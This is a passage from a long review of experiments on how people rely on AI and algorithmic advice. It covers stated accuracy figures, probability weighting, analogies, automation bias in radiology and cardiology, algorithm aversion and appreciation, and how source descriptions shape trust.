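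Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who each judged twenty reviews with the machine's answer on screen from the start. Participants were right 61.9% of the time without an accuracy figure, and 74.6% of the time when they were told the machine was approximately 87% accurate.

Lai and Tan then replaced the true figure with false ones of 70%, 60% and 50%, without changing the machine's answers. Acceptance fell only slightly as the stated figure fell. Even participants who read 50% followed the machine significantly more often than participants who saw no figure. On a question with two equally common answers, 50% accuracy is no better than chance. Someone who is also guessing loses no accuracy by following such a machine, but the figure gives them little reason to follow it more.

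Rewording the figure removed most of its effect. Some participants saw the statement of 50% accuracy followed by "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". They followed the machine about 10% less often than people who saw only the percentage, and Lai and Tan found no significant difference between them and people who saw no figure. The added words helped them understand the figure, but it was false, and the machine was actually right 87% of the time. As a result, their own accuracy fell by about 7% and they earned less.

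For the same reason, the jump from 61.9% to 74.6% is poor evidence that the true figure helped people recognise the machine's mistakes. If people follow a machine with 87% accuracy in a share f of cases, without regard to whether it is right, their own accuracy will be:

Accuracy = 0.87 × f + 0.13 × (1 − f)

Following the machine 83% of the time instead of 66% would by itself produce the whole improvement. In a related version, the machine's answer came with a heatmap shading the words that counted most towards it. People in this group followed the machine 78.7% of the time, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 71.2%. Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly. People who saw the 87% figure also showed some ability to tell them apart, since they followed right answers significantly more often than wrong ones, but most of their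 gain probably came from following the machine more.

In another version of the experiment, Lai and Tan shaded words at random, so the heatmap contained no information about the machine's reasoning. Participants still accepted the machine's answer significantly more often than when they saw the answer alone. A useless accuracy figure may persuade people in the same way. Participants could have taken the percentage as a sign that somebody had built and tested the system properly, and paid less attention to whether the stated accuracy was any good.

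### Why the low figure had different effects

In both experiments, large differences in the stated accuracy figure produced modest differences in acceptance. The experiments disagree about whether showing a low figure increases acceptance compared with showing none, and chance doesn't explain this difference very well. Yin and colleagues, who found no such increase, had about 400 people for each figure, five times as many as Lai and Tan, so they were better able to detect one.

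The difference in wording is a plausible explanation for the different results. The speed-dating instructions explained the percentage by saying that the model's predictions "were correct on x%" of the people in an earlier data set. Participants judging hotel reviews saw only "an accuracy of approximately 50%", and the lift largely disappeared when a similar explanation was added. The speed-dating participants may therefore have behaved like the group that read "5 out of 10".

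The procedures also differed in when participants saw the model's answer. Speed-dating participants had already committed to their own answer, and a low accuracy figure gave them little reason to change it. Hotel-review participants could use the model's answer in forming their first opinion. They also had fewer clues to work with, because people are notoriously bad at spotting invented text, whereas a profile that includes how much someone liked their date contains fairly obvious clues. When people have almost no idea of the answer, any detail that makes the model seem more credible may be enough to persuade them to accept its recommendation.

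Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. The wording explanation has the most direct support because the effect shrank when Lai and Tan changed only the wording.

Both designs also made the accuracy figure hard to judge, because each participant saw only one. Whether 70% is good depends on the task and the alternatives. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward in which people saw pairs of models and chose the one they preferred. Stated accuracy was among the features that most affected their choices, along with the source of the algorithm and the size of its training data. People may see that 90% is better than 70% when they are shown both figures, but still not know what to do with 70% alone. Choosing between models also differs from giving up one's own answer for a model's.

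### How people weigh a percentage

People may also understand a percentage correctly and give it the wrong weight. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people who choose between gambles treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the weight w that a person gives to a probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

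γ sets the strength of the distortion. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gambles with gains. For a probability of 90%, the top of the fraction is 0.9^0.61 = 0.938. The sum in the brackets is 0.938 + 0.245 = 1.183, and raising it to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.318. The weight is 0.938 ÷ 1.318, or 0.71. Someone who weighed a model's accuracy this way would treat a 90% accurate model roughly as someone who took the figure at face value would treat a 71% accurate one.

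| Stated accuracy | Weight (γ = 0.61) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.79 |

*How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function* (Schley, Chan and colleagues, 2020) attributes the distortion to how people sort events into "not happening", "a chance" and "happening". A change in probability that crosses categories feels larger than an equal change within one. On this account, 60% and 70% would both be "a chance", while 95% may come close to "happening", which would fit the clusters in the speed-dating experiment. But Schley and colleagues also found that people categorise numerical risks differently from verbal descriptions of uncertainty. The curve can therefore change with the presentation, and a value of γ estimated from gambles may not apply to accuracy figures.

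It is also hard to explain with the curve why people follow accurate models too little, because the switching rule depends only on whether the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 70%, distorting both numbers gives 0.71 and 0.53, so the AI still has the higher number. The curve always rises, so applying it to both sides never reverses their order. It can produce a wrong decision only if the reviewer discounts the AI's figure more than their own ability. That could easily happen, since the AI's accuracy is given as a percentage and people mostly know their own as a feeling. A reviewer who compared a weight of 0.71 for the AI with an undistorted 75% for themselves would wrongly keep their own answer. In that case, the error comes as much from how people judge themselves as from how they read the AI's figure.

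The curve also implies that people respond differently depending on whether a developer reports successes or failures. "80% correct" gets a weight of 0.61. "20% incorrect" describes the same system, but the 20% gets a weight of 0.26, which leaves 0.74 for being right. If people applied the formula to whichever number they read, the system would look better when its developer reported the error rate. Other research on wording suggests the opposite, since shoppers rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled 75% lean than when it is labeled 25% fat. This is presumably because the word "fat" brings the drawback to mind, and "incorrect" might do the same. The formula leaves out such associations, so we can't use it to determine which wording would lead to more acceptance.

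### Explaining the figure with analogies

If misunderstanding the percentage were the main problem, a clearer explanation should improve decisions. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. For each application, they read twelve facts about the applicant, such as income and credit history, made a decision, saw the system's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the figure with a comparison that varied by participant. They were told that 75% was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

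Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people followed the system. The analogies did change how well people did, for the worse:

| What participants saw | Participants | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and 75% figure | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, figure and analogy | 102 | 48% |

The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%. All three groups scored well below that.

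The null result for the plain figure conflicts less with the speed-dating experiment than it seems to. In that experiment, stating an accuracy of 70% had no more effect than stating no figure, and the 75% used in the loan study is much closer to 70% than to 90%. He and colleagues chose 75% because at 90% or 95% following the system would have been too obviously sensible. They also planned their sample to detect a moderate effect, one that would account for about 6% of the variation between people. In the speed-dating experiment, stated accuracy had an effect of that size only on the switch fraction, before feedback, and when the figures compared included 90% and 95%. A smaller effect on the loan decisions could have gone undetected.

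Participants who were very familiar with an analogy's comparison reported a better understanding of the system and rated the analogy as more useful. On a five-point scale, the weather forecast analogy averaged 3.7 for usefulness and the French train analogy averaged 2.4. One participant objected that they had never taken a French train. But neither familiarity with the comparison nor skill with numbers had a significant effect on reliance or accuracy. Of the 57 people who commented unfavourably on the analogies, 14 wrote that the percentage alone was enough.

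An analogy also leads people to judge the system by their opinion of the thing it is compared to. One participant who thought that weather forecasts were usually wrong assumed the system was too. The vaccine comparison has a different flaw, because an efficacy of 75% means that vaccinated people fall ill a quarter as often as unvaccinated people, which isn't the same as being right in three cases out of four. According to He and colleagues, the analogies may have drawn attention to the chance of error and made following the system feel riskier than deciding alone. That would explain the lower scores, although the measures of reliance didn't drop significantly.

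He and colleagues ran a second study to find out whether attitudes to particular analogies had hidden a benefit. Each of the 248 participants saw analogies from several domains, but the analogies again did not make reliance more appropriate. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) later studied analogies as explanations for non-experts and also found no quantitative support for a benefit, though participants' comments gave some reason to think that better analogies might help.

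He and colleagues conclude that participants probably understood the figure but overestimated their own skill. Someone who thinks they are right 80% of the time can understand a 75% figure and still see reason to ignore it. In a pilot study without any recommendations, twenty people got only 43% of the loan decisions right, and nothing in the task showed participants how badly they were doing. The explanation is an inference from what people did, not from what they believed about themselves. But it would also explain why the speed-dating participants followed the model more once they had seen both scores.

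The speed-dating results suggest that people should try the task before they use the model, as Yin and colleagues propose, so that they can judge how good they are at it. Trying the task may not be enough if people don't learn how well they did. The loan participants answered every case themselves before they saw the recommendation, but they received no score.

### Newer evidence

All three experiments used simple prediction models, and two date from 2019. People's assumptions about an AI's accuracy when they aren't given a figure may have changed since then. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) suggests that they have.

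*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* reports an experiment in which participants tried to tell truth from lies in game show transcripts, with advice from AIs of varying quality. When participants didn't know that an adviser was poor, they detected lies less well than they would have alone, but their performance recovered once they learned its quality. A good adviser helped whether or not they knew how good it was.

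The participants expected too much of the poorly performing AI, which contributed to their over-reliance on it. Telling them that its accuracy was low therefore protected them from relying on it too much. In the hotel-review experiment, a low figure made people follow the AI more, although both tasks involved detecting deception in text. One possible reason is that people in the 2019 hotel-review experiment expected little from an AI with no stated accuracy, so any figure improved their opinion of it, while people in the later experiment expected a lot. The two experiments also differ in other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

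People still underuse fairly good AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. That gain was about a third of what they could have achieved by always following the AI, if it performed at its historical level. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The reported statistics correspond to a sample of only about 27 people, and the comparison shows the effect of seeing the AI's answers, not of being told the 76% figure.

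No one seems to have directly replicated the speed-dating or hotel-review experiments with a current language model. One obstacle is that a chatbot may be nearly perfect on one kind of question and unreliable on another, so a figure from one test can mislead a user who asks about something else. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier work and describes a shift in research from accuracy figures and explanations in prediction tasks to explanations and expressions of uncertainty in the output of language models.

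*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions with a language model's help. The experiment varied what accompanied the model's answers rather than a figure for its overall accuracy. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as a high accuracy figure can. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike an overall percentage, a source or a contradiction belongs to a particular answer, so it can give people a reason to doubt that answer and not the others.

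## When a trusted system starts to fail

The model in the speed-dating experiments stayed equally accurate throughout. A system in use can get worse, for example when a software update introduces a fault. The reviewer is then supposed to notice, but the system's good reputation makes the decline harder to spot. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes that an AI is right 96% of the time. By the formula for disagreements, the doctor should assume that the AI is right in 89% of the cases where the two differ. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50% without the doctor's knowledge, it is right in only 25% of those cases, and the doctor will mistake most of the AI's errors for their own.

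### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

Schlicker and colleagues studied 48 people: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Participants read that an AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then used its help to classify forty recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of ten, then five of ten, then none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong.

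Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound on their own first and could then revise their answer. The published procedure includes no feedback on the correct classification, so participants could assess the AI only by their own judgment of the sounds.

On average, participants got 81% of the sounds right in the first block and 58% in the last. Accepting every recommendation in the first block would have scored 90%. In the other three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI, so they must have overridden some of its errors. But they were less accurate than the answer-first group had been before seeing the recommendations. Those unaided answers did not become detectably less accurate over the four blocks, so harder recordings probably don't explain the decline.

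Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did when asked directly about changes in the system.

In the last block, people who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's answer from the start. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Each group had 24 people and the groups did not differ overall, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm. But it doesn't support the idea that answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, helps people notice when a system is failing.

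### Who gets the blame for a disagreement

Participants' trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in their own classifications fell almost as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. In the group that answered first, confidence in the unaided answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. The unaided answers were still as good as before, though. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led the physicians to question themselves instead of the AI.

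Some arithmetic shows how that could happen. Without feedback, the main sign of a failing AI is that it disagrees with the reviewer more often. With a for the AI's accuracy and h for the reviewer's, as before, they disagree in a share of cases equal to a(1 − h) + h(1 − a). A reviewer who takes the 96% as settled can put a = 0.96 into this expression and work backwards from the disagreements to their own accuracy:

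Implied own accuracy = (0.96 − share of disagreements) ÷ 0.92

The table applies this to an imaginary physician who is right 75% of the time throughout.

| Actual accuracy of the AI | Expected disagreements in ten cases | Own accuracy implied by a 96% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 72% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 55% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 50% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 23% |

By the second block, this physician would conclude that they were barely better than a coin toss. The disagreements would not yet be strong evidence against the AI, since a system that really was 96% accurate would disagree with the physician five or more times out of ten in about one run in ten. The evidence is much stronger in the last block, because such a system would produce seven or more disagreements in only about one run in 180. The physician's implied accuracy of 23%, far below guessing, should also cast doubt on the 96% figure.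 So it is understandable that participants missed the early decline, but harder to excuse that so few reported it by the end.

The experiment cannot confirm that the accuracy figure was responsible, because every participant read the same figure. A comparison group that read 70%, or no figure, would have shown whether a lower figure makes people more alert. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the loss of confidence. The last block combined ten wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so their effects cannot be separated. Real malfunctions may be subtler and intermittent, and doctors on a ward have more information about the patient but less time.

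### Ten correct mammograms

People can also come to trust a system while using it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that guides the patient's further care. A supposed AI suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

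| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so experience mattered mainly when the AI was wrong. In those cases, even the most experienced group, who averaged over 15 years of practice, misclassified more than half of the mammograms. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), radiologists also spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. They may have been growing more trusting of the AI, or just getting used to the task.

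Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the results don't show how much that good start contributed. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misclassified without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers rated brain scans both with and without an AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protects against incorrect suggestions, and they suggest that it may protect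 more than the mammogram figures imply.

Sánchez (2026) reviews the clinical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that studies showing harm from reliance on AI, including the mammogram experiment, are too few or too limited in design to establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### People who abandon an algorithm

The best-known finding on algorithms that make mistakes is that people give up on them too easily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play admissions officers and predict past business students' performance as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, a second made 15 predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their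 bonus on their own predictions or the model's for all of the next ten students.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it forecast more accurately than people did. Three more experiments found the same effect. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the third, participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, so pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain the effect. In three of the four experiments, even participants who had seen the model beat the human chose it significantly less often than those who had seen none of its results.

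Part of this loss of confidence was deserved. In the first experiment, the control group, which had seen no results, expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. It did so about 18% of the time, judging by its average bonus at a dollar per hit over ten students. People who had seen its results guessed 28%, which was still too high. Participants also overrated themselves. The control group expected to come that close 37% of the time, but the human average was about 14%. Participants were right to think less of the model, but they misjudged how its accuracy compared with their own.

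Seeing the model's results was enough to erase its lead in confidence ratings. On a five-point scale, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in their own predictions at 2.70. Among people who had seen only the model's results, the ratings were 2.49 and 2.60. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that, across all their experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

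The physicians' trust in the heart-sound AI fell by about 0.4 points, roughly similar to the business forecasters' drop of 0.55, though the two groups were asked different questions. But the physicians also lost confidence in themselves, which the forecasters hardly did. One likely reason is that the forecasters saw the true result next to each of the model's predictions and knew the model had been wrong, while the physicians saw only that the AI disagreed with them.

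Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. Their task also made errors unusually visible, because a percentile forecast is almost never exactly right, and the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average. An AI that answers yes or no can be exactly right nine times out of ten. This may be one reason Yin and colleagues' participants followed their model more after feedback.

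### What feedback does to a track record

Comparing these experiments can't settle the role of feedback because they differ in too many ways. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback directly. Participants answered thirty two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their own answers. The first four conversations established the chatbot's track record. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against the participant's answer.

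In the most informative version, Jones and colleagues randomly decided whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The chatbot argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. The last question was one the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the chatbot was always wrong about it. The table shows how often it talked people out of the right answer.

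| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the chatbot less persuasive. It was slightly more persuasive than the chatbot that had always been right, though that difference could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people became much more wary of the chatbot that had been wrong.

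The left-hand column is more relevant to a system that has just begun to fail. People who had seen that the chatbot's four earlier answers were right gave up their own correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for people who had talked to an equally accurate chatbot without learning the results. Feedback protected people against a source that had already failed several times, but made them more vulnerable to the first error of a source with a perfect record. In an earlier version, where participants felt unsure about the last question, a chatbot with four confirmed successes persuaded people to accept a false answer in 96% of cases, compared with 71% for one that had been right half the time. Those two figures come from only 24 and 21 conversations, respectively.

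The chatbot was persuasive even without a track record. In another version with feedback, people sided with it in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation. A perfect record raised this only to 90%, an increase that was not significant on the planned test, while after a mixed record the figure was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in a chatbot and mostly lose trust rather than gain it.

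People also played the adviser in that version, and they won 50% of first disagreements, 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. A mixed record lowered the chatbot's win rate far more than a person's. This fits the claim by Dietvorst and colleagues that people forgive humans more readily. But the chatbot's win rate also started higher and so had more room to drop, and the human advisers often gave poor explanations even when arguing for the right answer.

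The participants were mostly psychology students with no money at stake, and the instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong. The chatbot was also trying to persuade them, which a heart-sound classifier doesn't do. But track record also had an effect without conversation, among participants who saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, 25% followed the last hint if the earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

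### Rejecting an error without doubting the source

Participants who received no feedback still noticed some of the chatbot's mistakes. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Although they rejected about half of its false claims, they were no less willing to listen to it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

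The physicians' results look similar. In every block after the first, physicians overrode some of the AI's errors, but few reported that it had got worse. Overriding a wrong recommendation requires a judgement about one heart sound, whereas noticing a malfunction requires the reviewer to remember a series of disagreements, decide who was right in each, and compare recent ones with earlier ones. A reviewer who treats each case separately can override errors without considering whether the system has got worse.

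### Outcomes that hide the error

Feedback may also fail to help if it doesn't show whether the recommendation was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat sixty fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive, but the drug worked equally well for both groups. The physicians decided whether to give it to each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

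In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, an AI labelled some patients "highly sensitive" and recommended the drug for them. Regardless of label, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, so the correct effectiveness rating was the difference, 50 out of 100, for both groups. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 on average for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest, so they overrated it mainly where the AI had recommended it.

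The physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with only about 14 of the 30 others, because fewer of the others received the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. But physicians left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, far too few to reveal a pattern.

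A second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that did nothing. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively. About 21 of 30 patients would recover in each group, so counting recoveries would have contradicted the labels. But the physicians saw treatment followed by recovery about 16 times in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 times in the other. Vinas and colleagues attribute the result partly to a known tendency to infer that a treatment works when treatment and recovery often occur together. Physicians who used the drug more also tended to think it more effective.

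The mistake may have more to do with labels than with AI. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, laypeople also made it with a classification that nobody had attributed to an AI. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that a doctor who knows nothing about the disease can sensibly defer to a system. That could justify the physicians' treatment decisions, but it is a weaker defense of their effectiveness ratings, which they gave after seeing sixty outcomes.

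### Being able to check

People don't need official feedback when they can tell for themselves whether the advice was good. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, had thirty people listen to songs after a system predicted whether they would like each one. Three systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Nobody told the listeners this, but their trust ratings reflected the differences after the first ten songs. A computer model of their responses suggested that they even learned to invert the worst system's predictions, expecting to like a song less when the system said they would like it.

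Reversing the AI's answers would have worked for the heart sounds too. When a yes-or-no system is always wrong, the opposite of its answer is always right, so a participant who recognised the failure could have scored 100% in the last block instead of 58%. But recognising the failure depends on the reviewer's own knowledge. A listener knows at once whether a song is enjoyable, while a physician may be unsure about a faint murmur even after replaying it. Jones and colleagues found the same dependence. The chatbot was less effective at talking people out of a correct answer when they were confident in it, but when they were unsure, it was about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones.

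Experts who can check an AI's output may also look less carefully. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the radiologists looked at the cancer less often and for less time, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%.

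### Choosing an adviser and judging a case

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked for a different kind of decision, in which participants chose a forecaster before seeing what the model would predict. In the student experiments, the choice applied to ten rounds, so participants couldn't accept the model's good predictions and reject the bad ones. A small loss of confidence can reverse the whole choice in that situation. In the airline experiments, participants chose for a single forecast and still turned away from the model, so the length of the commitment is not essential to this result.

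A reviewer, by contrast, has a specific recommendation to consider, which can be persuasive even when the reviewer doubts its source. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned after each of four consecutive conversations that the chatbot had been wrong. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so they probably would not have staked ten bonuses on it. It still persuaded them in 61% of the final conversations, on questions they felt unsure about. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance.

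No participant in these experiments made both kinds of decision about the same system, so we can only guess how much the format matters. If it matters a lot, a hospital could make both mistakes with the same AI. Managers who read a list of its errors might drop it even though it outperforms their staff, while doctors who see one recommendation at a time might keep accepting its output after it has stopped working.

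## How descriptions of the source change its credibility

Describing the source of a recommendation differently can change how people treat the same advice. Reviewers may see it attributed to a colleague, a large technology company, a specialist medical system or just "an AI", even when they have no accuracy figure or track record to judge it by.

### Competence, good intent and accountability

A description can suggest that a source is competent, and so likely to know the right answer. It can also suggest that the source is honest or well-intentioned, and so will share what it knows and not put its own interests first. A salesperson on commission, for example, may know a product thoroughly and still recommend it to the wrong customer. Accountability is separate from both, and means that someone will have to answer for a mistake. An anonymous commenter may be knowledgeable and well-meaning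 but lose nothing by being wrong.

*Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication* (Yuan, Allott and Kissine) draws on the theory of epistemic vigilance, according to which people evaluate both a message and the competence and honesty of its source. Honesty is hard to apply to a language model, which produces fluent statements without intending to communicate anything, but users can still ask whether its developer had a reason to slant the output. *The dynamics of human trust in AI* (Song and Hu, 2026) distinguishes trust in an AI's abilities from trust in its values. Its sample questionnaire items cover, for example, whether AI can give professional advice and whether it will misuse private data. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments and lists accountability as a separate topic alongside transparency and fairness.

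Most descriptions suggest several of these qualities at once. "A licensed nurse" implies training, a duty to patients and a licence that the nurse could lose. If people prefer the nurse's advice to an algorithm's, any of these could be the reason.

### The same number from people or an algorithm

The main evidence for algorithm appreciation comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which used the average of earlier participants' guesses as advice. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to people or to an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received 163 pounds as advice (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. The table shows the weight of advice in this experiment and three others.

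| Task | Human source | Weight when from people | Weight when from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' chart positions | Average of 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 48 participants | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a person's weight (university sample) | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

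These figures measure how much people revised their judgements, not their opinions about algorithms. The dating result also surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 decision researchers to forecast it, and on average the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

Participants gave both sources too little weight. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, the ideal weight for the average of n other people's estimates is n ÷ (n + 1), which is 0.5 for one person and over 0.99 for 275 people. Song forecasters gave the average of 275 people a weight of only 0.21. Calling the average an algorithm increased the weight participants gave it, but most of the shortfall remained.

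In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues described the sources in more detail to 671 people. The human advice came from one person chosen at random from a pool of 314, and the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. By the same formula, the ideal weights were 0.5 and almost 1, so participants underweighted the person's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66. They gave more weight to the algorithm, but the difference was much smaller than the description justified.

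These experiments compared the algorithm only with ordinary participants, so they don't show that people prefer an algorithm to an expert such as a doctor. Participants also hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, whereas seeing the model err put people off it in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task from that work and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own judgement.

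Professionals responded differently in a study by Logg and colleagues, which compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 online participants. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. But this accuracy comparison used only three events. The advice was good on one, a sales target that Tesla narrowly missed. It was poor on another, giving a 12% chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, which it did just before the deadline. With a different set of events, ignoring the advice might not have made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

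### The same X-ray advice from an AI or a radiologist

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared advice attributed to an AI with advice attributed to a human expert. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, and each participant saw six right and two wrong. Some participants read that the suggestions came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that they came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that their source had a performance record "on par with experts in the field".

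Participants rated the advice on a seven-point scale that combined how much they agreed with it, how useful they found it, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult the source again. Radiologists rated the AI's advice about half a point lower than the identical advice from Dr. Johnson. Among the other physicians, the difference was about 0.2 points and not significant. Since the two sources had the same stated record, the radiologists either didn't believe the AI's record or marked its advice down for something other than competence, but the combined rating can't distinguish between these explanations.

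The physicians' final decisions showed no such preference. The label had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was right. About 28% of radiologists accepted both wrong suggestions, and about 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both.

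In this experiment, Gaube and colleagues used an unusual measure of "diagnostic accuracy" that counted any rejection of a wrong suggestion as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. The score is therefore a doubtful measure of medical skill, but a direct measure of overreliance and underreliance. The physicians also gave no unaided diagnoses for comparison.

The radiologists rated AI advice lower than human advice but didn't discount it in their diagnoses, so a hospital that only surveyed them might have drawn the wrong conclusion. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect diagnoses, or that the ratings didn't reflect the radiologists' real attitudes. The preference for human advice also may not be stable, since physicians in a later experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct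 explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, rated the AI's advice higher.

### A student's model or Meta's

Other experiments always present the source as an AI but vary the description of that AI. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) recorded practice job interviews with 42 students from computer science courses. Some days later, the students rated the conciseness and anxiety of some of their own answers from 0 to 100. They then read a description of an AI, saw its supposed ratings of the same answers, and rated the answers again. Trained human coders had produced the ratings attributed to the AI.

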